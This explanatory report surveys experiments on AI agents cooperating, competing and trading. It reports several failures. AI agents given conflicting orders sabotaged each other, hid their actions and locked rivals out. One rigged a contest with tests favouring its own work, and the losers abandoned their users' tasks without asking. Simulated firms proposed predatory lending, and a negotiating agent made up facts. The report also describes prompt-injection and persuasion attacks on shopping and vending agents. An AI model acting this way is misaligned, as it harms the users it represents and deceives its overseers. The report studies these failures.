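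Teams do better when their members barely depend on each other. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source programs for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all of them shared an online forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were genuine and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code.

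With Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, the team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The team also used about four times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes: 27 million, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The team still found more flaws per million tokens, about ten compared with three.

However, about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. For the core code alone, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens used per flaw found. The team may have done better overall mainly because it could look wherever flaws were easy to find. To measure what the forum contributed, Anthropic would need to run 45 agents with the same budget and freedom but no way to communicate.

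Some evidence suggests that the team worked differently from the independent agents. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Despite its larger budget, the team missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so there is good reason to use both methods when a program needs to be secure.

An agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't hinder another agent's search, but when agents build one program together, one agent's mistake can disrupt the others' work. Anthropic tested this kind of collaboration by having groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared program and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but the groups accepted few of them. Many proposals conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

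Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping out of each other's files. Human programmers do this too, and it works as long as the job divides neatly. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted. Every group's game was slow and confusing to play, so smooth teamwork didn't make up for the models' poor sense of what makes a game enjoyable.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

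The agents in these teams shared a goal, but colleagues sometimes receive conflicting instructions. Anthropic had seen this happen in real use and recreated it in an experiment. Three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

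Copies of every model quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and disguised some of what they did. In some runs, agents eventually shut the others out, and in others all but one gave up. But some agents worked out that their rivals were simply following different orders, and negotiated a truce. Many of these agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

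With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. When runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled, it was usually within two hours.

The truce rate makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. A run counted as a truce if all three agents eventually agreed to one, even if one agent had first locked the others out, as happened in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner. On real servers, the damage agents do before a truce could matter more than whether they reach one.

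A truce between agents may also fail the people they work for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. When it won, the others gave up the task their users had given them, which settled a disagreement between three users without consulting any of them.

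Outside rules could prevent most of this harm. The agents were able to fight because all of them had administrator rights over the same server. If only one agent at a time had been allowed to replace the software, the other two would have found it locked and had to ask why. The rule wouldn't settle which language to use, but that decision belongs to the people who gave the orders. An agent would still need to understand that the lock was a sign of a colleague at work, not another obstacle to get around.

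### A consultancy staffed by agents

Agents that work well together can also harm others. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with simulated firms built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used the company's Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the 12 tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. The agents in the consultancy had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed each other. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers asked the single agent to imagine a discussion among the same kinds of consultants before writing its proposal.

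A language model then gave each proposal two scores from 0 to 1, one for business value and one for ethics. The business score used the criteria of a consulting competition, such as innovation and cost savings. The criteria for ethics were adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave.

The other two tasks went to a software team, whose results the researchers could measure directly. One was to write a program that recommends news articles. Its business score depended on views and its ethics score on how little misinformation it recommended. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its business score depended on cost and its ethics score on how few cases it missed.

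In one consulting job, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. In their blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. It refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. The simulated firm scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending, so such a plan could also cost the bank money.

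About 22% of the difference in ethics scores arose because single agents refused more often and refusing earned a perfect score. The rest of the difference remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client had asked. They also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing which came from a firm. These raters, who were online workers rather than experts in ethics, gave the firms' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, a somewhat smaller difference than between the language model's averages of 0.42 and 0.85.

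Dividing up the work seems to have caused much of the problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, simply did their part. Some of these narrower agents ignored emails from the agents that objected and later stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from colleagues who had no objections. In the software team, one agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

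The researchers repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated for safety as an agent. The table shows the firm's score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
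| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

The newer model, Opus 4.5, nearly eliminated the ethics gap between the single agent and the team in consulting and sepsis treatment. For news, it made both more careful by the same amount, so the team stayed just as far behind.

Where the ethics gap closed, the business advantage disappeared too. The older firm may have scored so well mainly because it proposed things that a single agent would have refused to. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so a team could still be worth having for ordinary work. But if agents get better results after a company organises them into a team, the company should check how they did it.

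The gap also depends on who made the model. Firms built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were no less ethical on average than the single agent, because the single agent also scored low on ethics. With GPT-5 mini, the single agent often got better business results, since the agents in the firm had trouble even sending each other correctly formatted emails.

### Job titles, reviewers and people

In the fantasy-game experiment, Anthropic tried giving agents clearer roles, as companies usually do with people when teamwork is poor. It assigned agents to teams for programming, artistic direction and play-testing, and in another version made one agent the chief executive, but neither change made much difference. Shen and colleagues tried 90 structures for their consultancy, from flat to strictly hierarchical and with between 3 and 16 agents, and found that structure had little effect on ethics. Narrow roles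 were part of the problem there, because most agents lost sight of what the whole proposal would do to customers.

More specific agreements look more promising. In the CooperBench pairs that succeeded, agents sometimes divided the work by exact lines of code, or one offered two complete plans and the other picked one, and both confirmed who would do what. Such agreements were rare, and the researchers didn't test whether imposing them would have helped the failing pairs. They repeatedly refined their instructions to encourage better coordination, but the gains were marginal.

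Another common remedy is to add a reviewer. In the simulated software team, agents reviewing a colleague's work tended to run the existing tests and approve it without checking whether it fitted with their own work. Shen and colleagues found that simple forms of review didn't close the ethics gap. A reviewer that sees only the finished work can't tell which objections its colleagues dropped earlier, so giving every agent a way to send objections straight to the client would probably help more.

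A human arbiter would be most useful in the conflict over programming languages, because the three agents need one decision and a person can make it without reading any code. In the maze, a person could help only if the agents detected their misunderstanding, and the two copies of Grok 3 didn't. In CooperBench, a human would have had to compare both agents' code closely enough to notice one wrong default value, which would take up much of the time the agents were meant to save.

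How much a person adds probably depends on what she knows. In a study of coding agents by Anthropic's economic researchers, people who knew the subject of the task well succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Programming skill didn't make the same difference. Experts in the subject did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. This fits the maze results, where the partner that began by describing the problem clearly improved everything that followed. But experts may choose different tasks, so the data don't show that expertise caused the difference. The data also don't show how the agents would have done alone.

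No person can oversee everything a large team of agents does. In the fantasy-game experiment, 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed a change every 44 seconds on average. EconoTimes reported that agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in six days during the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, or about eight a minute. At that pace, agents have to settle nearly all their disagreements themselves and recognise the few that a person should decide.

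## Language agents that bargain and buy for people

An agent that sells a bicycle to another person's agent needs that agent's agreement to make the sale, but every extra dollar it gets is one the other person has to pay. Unlike colleagues whose orders conflict, the two agents have no shared employer who can settle the matter.

### One sale

Suppose the bicycle's owner would accept any price of at least $40, and a buyer would pay up to $60. If they trade at a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 60 − *p*. The gains add up to $20 whatever the price. At $50, each gains $10. At $58, the seller gains $18 and the buyer $2, which is still better for the buyer than no deal.

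The two agents have to cooperate to get the $20. They must find each other, notice that a deal is possible and reach it before either gives up. They can also raise the total to $26 by including delivery, if it would cost the seller $2 and save the buyer $8. But they compete over the price, and what helps an agent reach a deal can hurt it on price, or the reverse. A buyer's agent that reveals the $60 limit makes a deal almost certain but also gives the seller a reason to ask for $59.

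Hiding the limit can also do harm, because it can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose the buyer and seller each report a limit to a website, which arranges a sale at the midpoint if the buyer's reported limit is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer's true limit is $60, and she thinks the seller is equally likely to report $40 or $56. If she reports $60, she pays $50 or $58 and gains $6 on average. If she reports $40, she gains $20 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $10 on average. She therefore does better by understating her limit, but if the seller's limit is $56, they miss a deal worth a total of $4 to them.

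A fixed price of $58 would solve this example, but there is no general solution. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if both limits are private and can lie anywhere in overlapping ranges, no rule can secure every worthwhile deal while leaving both sides free to walk away and using no outside money. The telephone auction avoided this problem because only the carriers had private costs. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces such results from trading floors to AI agents and concludes that new technology changes the cost of these constraints but does not remove them.

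Agents could still make many more deals worthwhile. If photographing the bicycle, answering messages and haggling take each side $12 worth of effort, a sale that creates $20 of value isn't worth the trouble. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents that search, negotiate and pay to greatly reduce that effort. Users will have to weigh the effort saved against the quality of the agent's decisions.

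### A classified market run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's San Francisco employees during one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with no fixed bargaining procedure and without consulting anyone.

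The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Afterwards the people met and handed over the goods, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, in which no goods changed hands. In the real market and one of the other versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the four differed. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no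 effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Probability that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. Opus sold one person's broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 by asking for $60 and letting several interested buyers bid it up. Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35. Some of Opus's average advantage may come from finding better opportunities, because agents chose whom to trade with.

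If a buyer and a seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel, leaving the price 23 cents higher. Each person has a reason to pay for the stronger model, but on price alone they gain nothing as a pair. The upgrade could still be worthwhile for everyone if it led to deals that nobody would otherwise have made. The totals don't show whether it did. The real market produced 186 deals and the other three averaged 199, but one of those three, like the real market, ran entirely on Opus.

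Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Fairness ratings were nearly identical, at 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a real preference that the study was too small to detect. If 61% of people preferred their Opus results, as in this group, a study would need about 170 people who had used both models to have a good chance of detecting the preference.

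Anthropic also showed these participants the results of all four markets before asking them, whereas an ordinary customer sees only one price. A buyer who would have paid $60 for the bicycle and gets it for $55 is pleased to save $5 and has no way of knowing that another agent would have saved her $15.

Telling agents to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Buyers who did so didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that this conflicts somewhat with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects the results.

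The participants were colleagues, and Anthropic had deliberately kept the market friendly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how these agents would handle someone determined to cheat. Even under these conditions, an agent arranging a day out with someone's dog made up details about moving into a new home. The two people still enjoyed their day with the dog, but an agent that makes up details about a used car could get the person it represents sued.

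### What the agent doesn't know about its person

One participant in Project Deal ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. His agent had guessed his taste correctly but had no information about his belongings. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment, measured how well agents understood the people they represented.

Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes chatting with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their ranking with their agent's.

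The agent and its person agreed on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 pairs correctly, while tossing a coin would get 22 or 23 right. As Anthropic says, this is surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent choosing between two of the books would pick the wrong one about two times in five, however well it negotiated. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their participants.

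An agent could ask the person it works for more questions, but answering them takes effort that the agent is meant to save her. Suppose getting the wrong one of two books would reduce her enjoyment by an amount she values at $5. If the agent chooses wrongly 39% of the time and one question would always prevent the mistake, asking is worth 0.39 × 5, or about $1.95, to her. The interruption might bother her more than that. For a job offer or an apartment, where a wrong choice matters much more, the same calculation nearly always favors asking.

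Anthropic then repeated each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid, reports that the original exchange involved 201 employees. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, and the other half had orders to make sure everyone else also got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Haiku to Opus raised scores by about 0.12.

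So the considerate agents did only slightly worse for their own people. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* explains that part of this loss came from agents sometimes accepting a less preferred book so that everyone would get one. That may be reasonable among colleagues swapping books, but it is harder to justify when an agent is negotiating its principal's rent with a property company.

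### Choosing among offers

In both of Anthropic's markets, the other agents belonged to people who wanted the experiment to go well. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, built a market where agents had less reason to trust each other. In a typical simulation, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or home repairs among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searched a directory, wrote to some of the businesses, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers measured how much the customers valued what they got, minus what they paid.

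When given ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible score. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of businesses often led to worse choices. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The agents also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. Suppose three plumbers' offers would leave a customer $5, $10 and $15 better off, and they arrive in random order. Accepting the first gains her $10 on average, while waiting for all three and choosing the best gains her $15. Once the plumbers learn that the first reply wins, the most expensive one can answer instantly and take every job, leaving each customer only $5 better off.

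The researchers then let some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. These businesses claimed awards they hadn't won, invented crowds of satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Some used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message to get the agent reading it to obey them as if they came from its user. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulators.

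Those models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist the same tricks. But manipulators in a market still have a reason to look for new tricks, even ones that rarely work. A trick that fools one agent in a thousand would fool about a thousand agents if a program sent it to a million.

Ordinary persistence can work too. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, the Hebrew version of a reporter's account, describes a Claude-based agent that ran a snack machine at the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025. After nearly 70 journalists joined its Slack channel, they talked it into giving away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing", and the shop lost more than $1,000. One reporter used more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and another made up a company rule.

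In an earlier trial at Anthropic, a shopkeeping agent had also sold metal cubes at a loss because customers were enthusiastic about them. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. A line of code that forbids selling below cost would prevent the losses on the cubes, much as a price ceiling would have stopped the textbook's price from climbing so high. It wouldn't help with the soft drink offer, because the agent has to recognise that an offer is good.

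### Rules for a market of agents

By October 2026, consumer agents such as Muse and Instinct had begun searching for and comparing offers on people's behalf. In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) expects them to eventually deal directly with sellers' agents. Anthropic warns that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and that dealings between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone knows how to make agents' dealings with each other go well.

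Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, describe what new institutions might look like in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They classify markets of agents by whether people design them or they emerge on their own, and by how easily money and problems can spread between them and the human economy. Anthropic's three extra markets were sealed off, because nobody could gain or lose real money or goods in them. Tomasev and colleagues expect a large agent economy to emerge unplanned and with few barriers, and they want people to design it deliberately instead.

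One of their proposals is to give every person's agents the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for scarce resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's goods by auction, each starting with an equal number of clamshells. If two agents each have 100 tokens and both want a computer on Monday morning, the one whose user has an urgent deadline can bid 80 and make do with less for the rest of the week. Being rich gives a user no advantage. But equal budgets don't make the agents equally skilled. Everyone in Project Deal started with $100, and people represented by Haiku still got worse prices.

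Other proposals aim to build trust between strangers by giving agents digital credentials that others can check, such as proof that an agent acts for a real person or has a record of honouring its deals. These credentials could be more useful than the bare reputation records that language models handled badly in the dilemma games, because a seller's agent could require a particular credential before it starts to talk.

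Companies have already published protocols, shared formats that let agents from different firms exchange messages and payments. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) lets agents work with each other, and its Agent Payments Protocol (2025) covers purchases. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a competing standard for checkout, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in 2025. With Google's two protocols, an agent could buy a bicycle like this:

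1. It reads the seller's "agent card", a file that lists what the seller's agent can do and how to contact it.
2. The two agents exchange messages in a common format. What they write is up to them.
3. The buyer's agent presents a mandate, a digitally signed record of what its user has authorised.
4. The seller signs the final offer, and the payment company checks it against the mandate before moving the money.

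If the user authorised a bicycle for at most $60, the payment company can refuse a charge of $75, even if the seller persuaded the agent to pay it. The signatures also help establish later who agreed to what. The seller shouldn't be able to read the $60 limit, though, or it will ask for $60. Cryptographic proofs can show that a price is within a limit without revealing the limit, and Tomasev and colleagues suggest using them to protect agents' private information.

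None of these steps determines whether $55 is a good price or who should get the bicycle if five agents try to buy it. Aldridge calls this allocation and considers it the layer that agent-commerce protocols still lack. Without a rule for it, the fastest agent will usually win. Stock exchanges have had the same problem with high-speed traders, and one remedy is to collect orders for a short time and settle them together. A marketplace could similarly hold all the plumbers' offers for ten minutes and deliver them in random order. An offer made in one second would then have no advantage over one made in nine minutes, even if the customer's agent always took the first one it received. The customer would have to wait, however, which matters if a pipe has burst.

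### Loyal to one side, fair to the other

The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit, the company wanted to understand how lawyers push for their clients while respecting a fair outcome. It was also considering signed documents that would set out an agent's instructions and the rules it must follow. Other open questions were how often an agent should check with its user and how far it should trust other agents. Anthropic declined to comment.

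Lawyers have a partial answer to the first question. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side, but under its official commentary, statements about what a client would settle for ordinarily don't count as such facts. The bicycle seller's lawyer could generally say that her client won't go below $50 when he would take $40, but not that the brakes are new when they aren't.

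It's unclear whether agents should be as free to bluff as human negotiators. A buyer dealing with a lawyer who bluffs can learn something from the lawyer's tone and reputation. If millions of copies of one model bluff about their final price, buyers' agents will learn to ignore such claims, and a seller who really can't go lower will lose deals. An agent could instead keep its limit secret without lying by declining to state it.

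A loyal agent therefore gives up little by following rules about method, such as bans on false claims and prompt injection, as long as the rules bind both sides. But restraint on price costs the principal money. If a seller's agent settles for $50 when the buyer would have agreed to $58, the seller gets $8 less than she could have. She might want her agent to do this. One participant in Project Deal asked his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his coworkers, while another wanted his to start with very low offers. Haggling ruthlessly for the first man would get him a better price but go against his wishes.

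Being pleasant may also help an agent bargain. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, and her colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, over matters such as jobs and rental contracts. Warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones, according to Realtid, which cites MIT Sloan's account. The study's paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), adds that dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Both results make sense in the bicycle sale, where a friendly agent is more likely to reach a deal and get some of the $20, and a forceful one gets more of it if the deal goes through.

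In one of these negotiations, an agent tried prompt injection to extract private information from its counterpart. Agents therefore need some suspicion, but Anthropic reportedly doesn't want them to become "paranoid". Suppose an agent gains $10 from a deal with an honest partner and loses $60 from a deal with a cheat. It should go ahead only if the chance of a cheat is below 10 / 70, or about 14%. If the marketplace holds the payment until the goods arrive, the loss might shrink to $5, and the agent can accept a risk of up to 10 / 15, or about 67%. This safeguard lets the agent trust much more readily even if it is no better at detecting cheats.

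The agent's maker can also have interests that conflict with the user's. Suppose one shop sells a bicycle for $50, and another sells the same bicycle for $55 and pays the agent's maker a $3 commission. An agent that recommends the second shop costs its user $5 to earn its maker $3. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers and the businesses that deploy agents could steer them this way, and that no rule requires them to disclose such conflicts. It proposes a legal duty of loyalty for consumer agents, particularly in fields such as finance and health care.

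The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative examined the terms of four consumer AI products and found that all four shifted risk to the user and none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, proposes testing how loyally agents behave instead of relying only on the legal debate about what they owe users. In the bicycle example, a tester could add the $3 commission, keep everything else the same and see whether the recommendation changes.

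In their report on Project Swap, Anthropic's researchers compare agents with human brokers, who must pass an exam before they may trade for clients and must seek the best available price. They suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood the person they represent. These checks would catch an agent that gives its stock away, but they would do less about the difference between Opus and Haiku, since both might pass. Vaccaro worries that the gap in bargaining power will widen if the strongest agents go mainly to people who can afford them. If testers had each agent sell the same bicycle to the same buyer and published the prices, customers could at least find out how much money they might lose by using a weaker agent.

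## Agents that see, hear and act

A multimodal agent takes in images, sound or video as well as text, and acts on a screen or through a body. A robot helping in a kitchen, for example, has to work out what its partner is doing from images and sounds, while two agents haggling over a bicycle in writing can each reread everything the other has sent.

Partners in the same room rarely see the same things, so they have to establish what they both know. People do much of this without words, by looking at an object, pointing at it or reaching for it. They also have to time their actions, because a plate falls if the person handing it over lets go a second too early.

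### The mug that moved

Suppose Rosa and a household robot are tidying a kitchen. The robot sees a mug on the table and adds it to its list of things to put away. While the robot is facing the pantry, Rosa picks up the mug and walks to the sink. The robot turns round and sets off to fetch the mug that Rosa is holding.

Several faults could cause this. The robot's vision software may not have recognised the mug in Rosa's hand, which would be a failure of perception. The software may have recognised the mug, but the robot didn't update its list. Or the list may have been correct, but the robot failed to account for Rosa being at the sink, where she could wash the mug herself. The last two are failures of cooperation, and a better camera wouldn't fix them.

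The robot also has to keep track of what Rosa can see. If it opens the dishwasher and finds it full, but she can't see inside, it should tell her before she carries over a stack of plates.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by giving the robot a perfect list of where everything is. Suppose it makes 40 mistakes in 100 trials using its camera, 25 with the perfect list, and 10 when the researchers also tell it what Rosa is doing. Then roughly 15 of the mistakes come from perception and another 15 from losing track of Rosa.

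A rule that Rosa clears the table and the robot puts away the shopping would prevent the clash over the mug. But if Rosa picks up a bag of rice to help, the robot still has to notice.

### Slower than working alone

Many later experiments build on *PARTNR*, a benchmark from Meta that Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) describe as the largest of its kind. It has 100,000 household tasks in 60 simulated houses. In constraint-free tasks, either partner can do any part in any order. Spatial tasks require a certain arrangement, such as books next to each other on a shelf. Temporal tasks have steps that must be done in order, such as removing the candles before setting the table. Heterogeneous tasks include something the robot can't do, such as washing dishes.

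The researchers had 129 people do these tasks by steering a simulated human with a keyboard and mouse. Some worked alone, some with a second person who steered the robot, and some with a robot controlled by a language model.

| Team | Steps needed | Tasks completed | Robot's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2,370 | 93% | 59% |
| One person alone | 3,047 | 93% | – |
| Person and Llama 3.1 8B, trained on such tasks | 3,443 | 92% | 26% |
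| Person and Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 4,268 | 91% | 16% |

People needed 13% more steps with the smaller model than they did alone, and 40% more with the larger one. A second person steering the same robot reduced the steps by 22%, so the robot's body didn't cause the extra steps. The smaller model may have done better because of its training or because it responded 8.6 times faster, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

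Chang and colleagues also replaced the person with a second copy of the 70B model. The models received a text description of the house instead of images. A single model controlling both bodies needed 2,298 steps. Two models, each controlling one body, needed 3,295, more than the 2,519 that one agent working alone needed. The success rate was 73 or 74% in all three cases.

In these tests, poor perception made tasks fail, while poor cooperation mainly wasted time. Two agents with accurate information about the house but error-prone movement skills succeeded in 57% of tasks. They succeeded in only 30% when they had to build their picture of the house from camera data.

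A single planner can direct two robots, as in a warehouse, but it can't direct Rosa.

### Watching a partner and guessing her next move

Later research comes close to the problem of the mug. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, used PARTNR tasks but limited each agent to what was in its own field of view. They took the information straight from the simulator, so no agent could mistake a mug for a bowl. They then switched three aids on and off separately:

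1. An agent could see what its partner was doing when they were in the same room, and updated its record of anything the partner was carrying.
2. Agents in the same room pooled what they knew about where objects were.
3. An agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2 and two Llama models on 1,000 tasks. Seeing the partner's activity reduced wasted effort for every model. Pooling knowledge cut the number of steps by up to 25% but had little effect on success. Predicting the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. A plan based on a wrong guess can easily be worse than a plan made without one, and the two Llama models got the type of the partner's next action wrong more than half the time, even when they knew where everything was.

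The weakest model did worst when it had pooled knowledge but couldn't see its partner's activity. The pooled records didn't show who had moved an object. A robot with such records might learn that the mug is in the sink but not that Rosa put it there, and move it again.

The "human" in this study was also a language model, so the results may not apply to people. A person can adapt to a robot's mistakes, which is probably why teams with a person in the PARTNR study still completed over 90% of their tasks.

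### Handing things over

The agents in *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) worked from first-person images of a simulated apartment. In half of the 192 test cases they could go anywhere, and in the other half each agent had to stay in its own rooms and pass objects to its partner. They could message each other, and the researchers normally told them where the objects were. The table shows how often the agents completed the whole task.

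| Model | One agent, open apartment | Two agents, open apartment | Two agents, separate rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 77% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58% | 80% | 36% |
| InternVL-3.5-241B | 83% | 72% | 3% |

In the open apartment, a single agent had 60 steps, while each member of a pair had 30. A pair that matched a single agent's score therefore did the work in about half the time. By that standard, most of these models cooperated usefully, which is more encouraging than the PARTNR results.

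InternVL scored 83% working alone, which suggests that it could see well enough. Pairs of InternVL agents did worse than a single agent, and they had the highest rate of both agents trying to grab the same object. The separate rooms are a less clean comparison, because handing over an object is also a new physical task.

Removing the messages while leaving the images unchanged is a better test of cooperation. Without messages, Gemma's success rate in separate rooms fell from 82% to 18%. The researchers also tested perception by no longer telling the agents where to find things. In the open apartment, Gemma pairs' success rate then fell from 83% to 23%, even though they had more steps. The agents now had to choose where to search as well as recognise what they saw.

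Cooperation can also spread perception errors from one agent to another. In 1 to 1.5% of cases, an agent wrongly believed that the task was finished and told its partner, and the team stopped too early. This usually ruined the task.

A shared record of who was doing what helped pairs of Qwen agents in the open apartment, where they mainly had to avoid doing the same job twice, but it made them less successful in separate rooms. Liu and colleagues suggest that handovers need explicit messages because both agents have to be in the right place at the right time.

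Timing matters even more when two robots hold the same object. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), humanoid robots carried out five tasks together, two of them in the real world, where they had to get through a narrow door and around a corner. A small model trained for these tasks did as well as a human operator in the three simulated tasks and nearly as well in the real ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had no such training, failed far more often. It also took 6.46 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the small model. Robots walking at half a metre per second would cover more than 3 metres while waiting for Astra, and less than 3 centimetres while waiting for the small model. However, Astra's failures may be explained equally well by its lack of training or its slowness. With only ten trials per task, small differences could also be due to chance.

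### Games played from pictures

Visual games allow researchers to score perception and cooperation separately. In *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models played ten games from images, including versions of Hanabi and Overcooked. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall result on each of three tests:

- It recognised 84.9% of visual elements, such as the positions of objects.
- It predicted 46.6% of other players' next moves, compared with 23% for random guessing.
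- It scored 31.4 for its own play, on a scale where random play scores 0 and near-ideal play scores 100. People averaged 62.7.

A model that recognises 84.9% of elements will get all ten right in a ten-element scene only about 19% of the time, if its errors are independent. But when Xu and colleagues replaced the images with text descriptions in three of the games, the reasoning models played only slightly better. Recognition errors therefore explain little of their weak play in those games.

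One common mistake in Hanabi was to predict a partner's move using cards the partner couldn't see. The kitchen robot would make the same mistake if it assumed Rosa knew the dishwasher was full.

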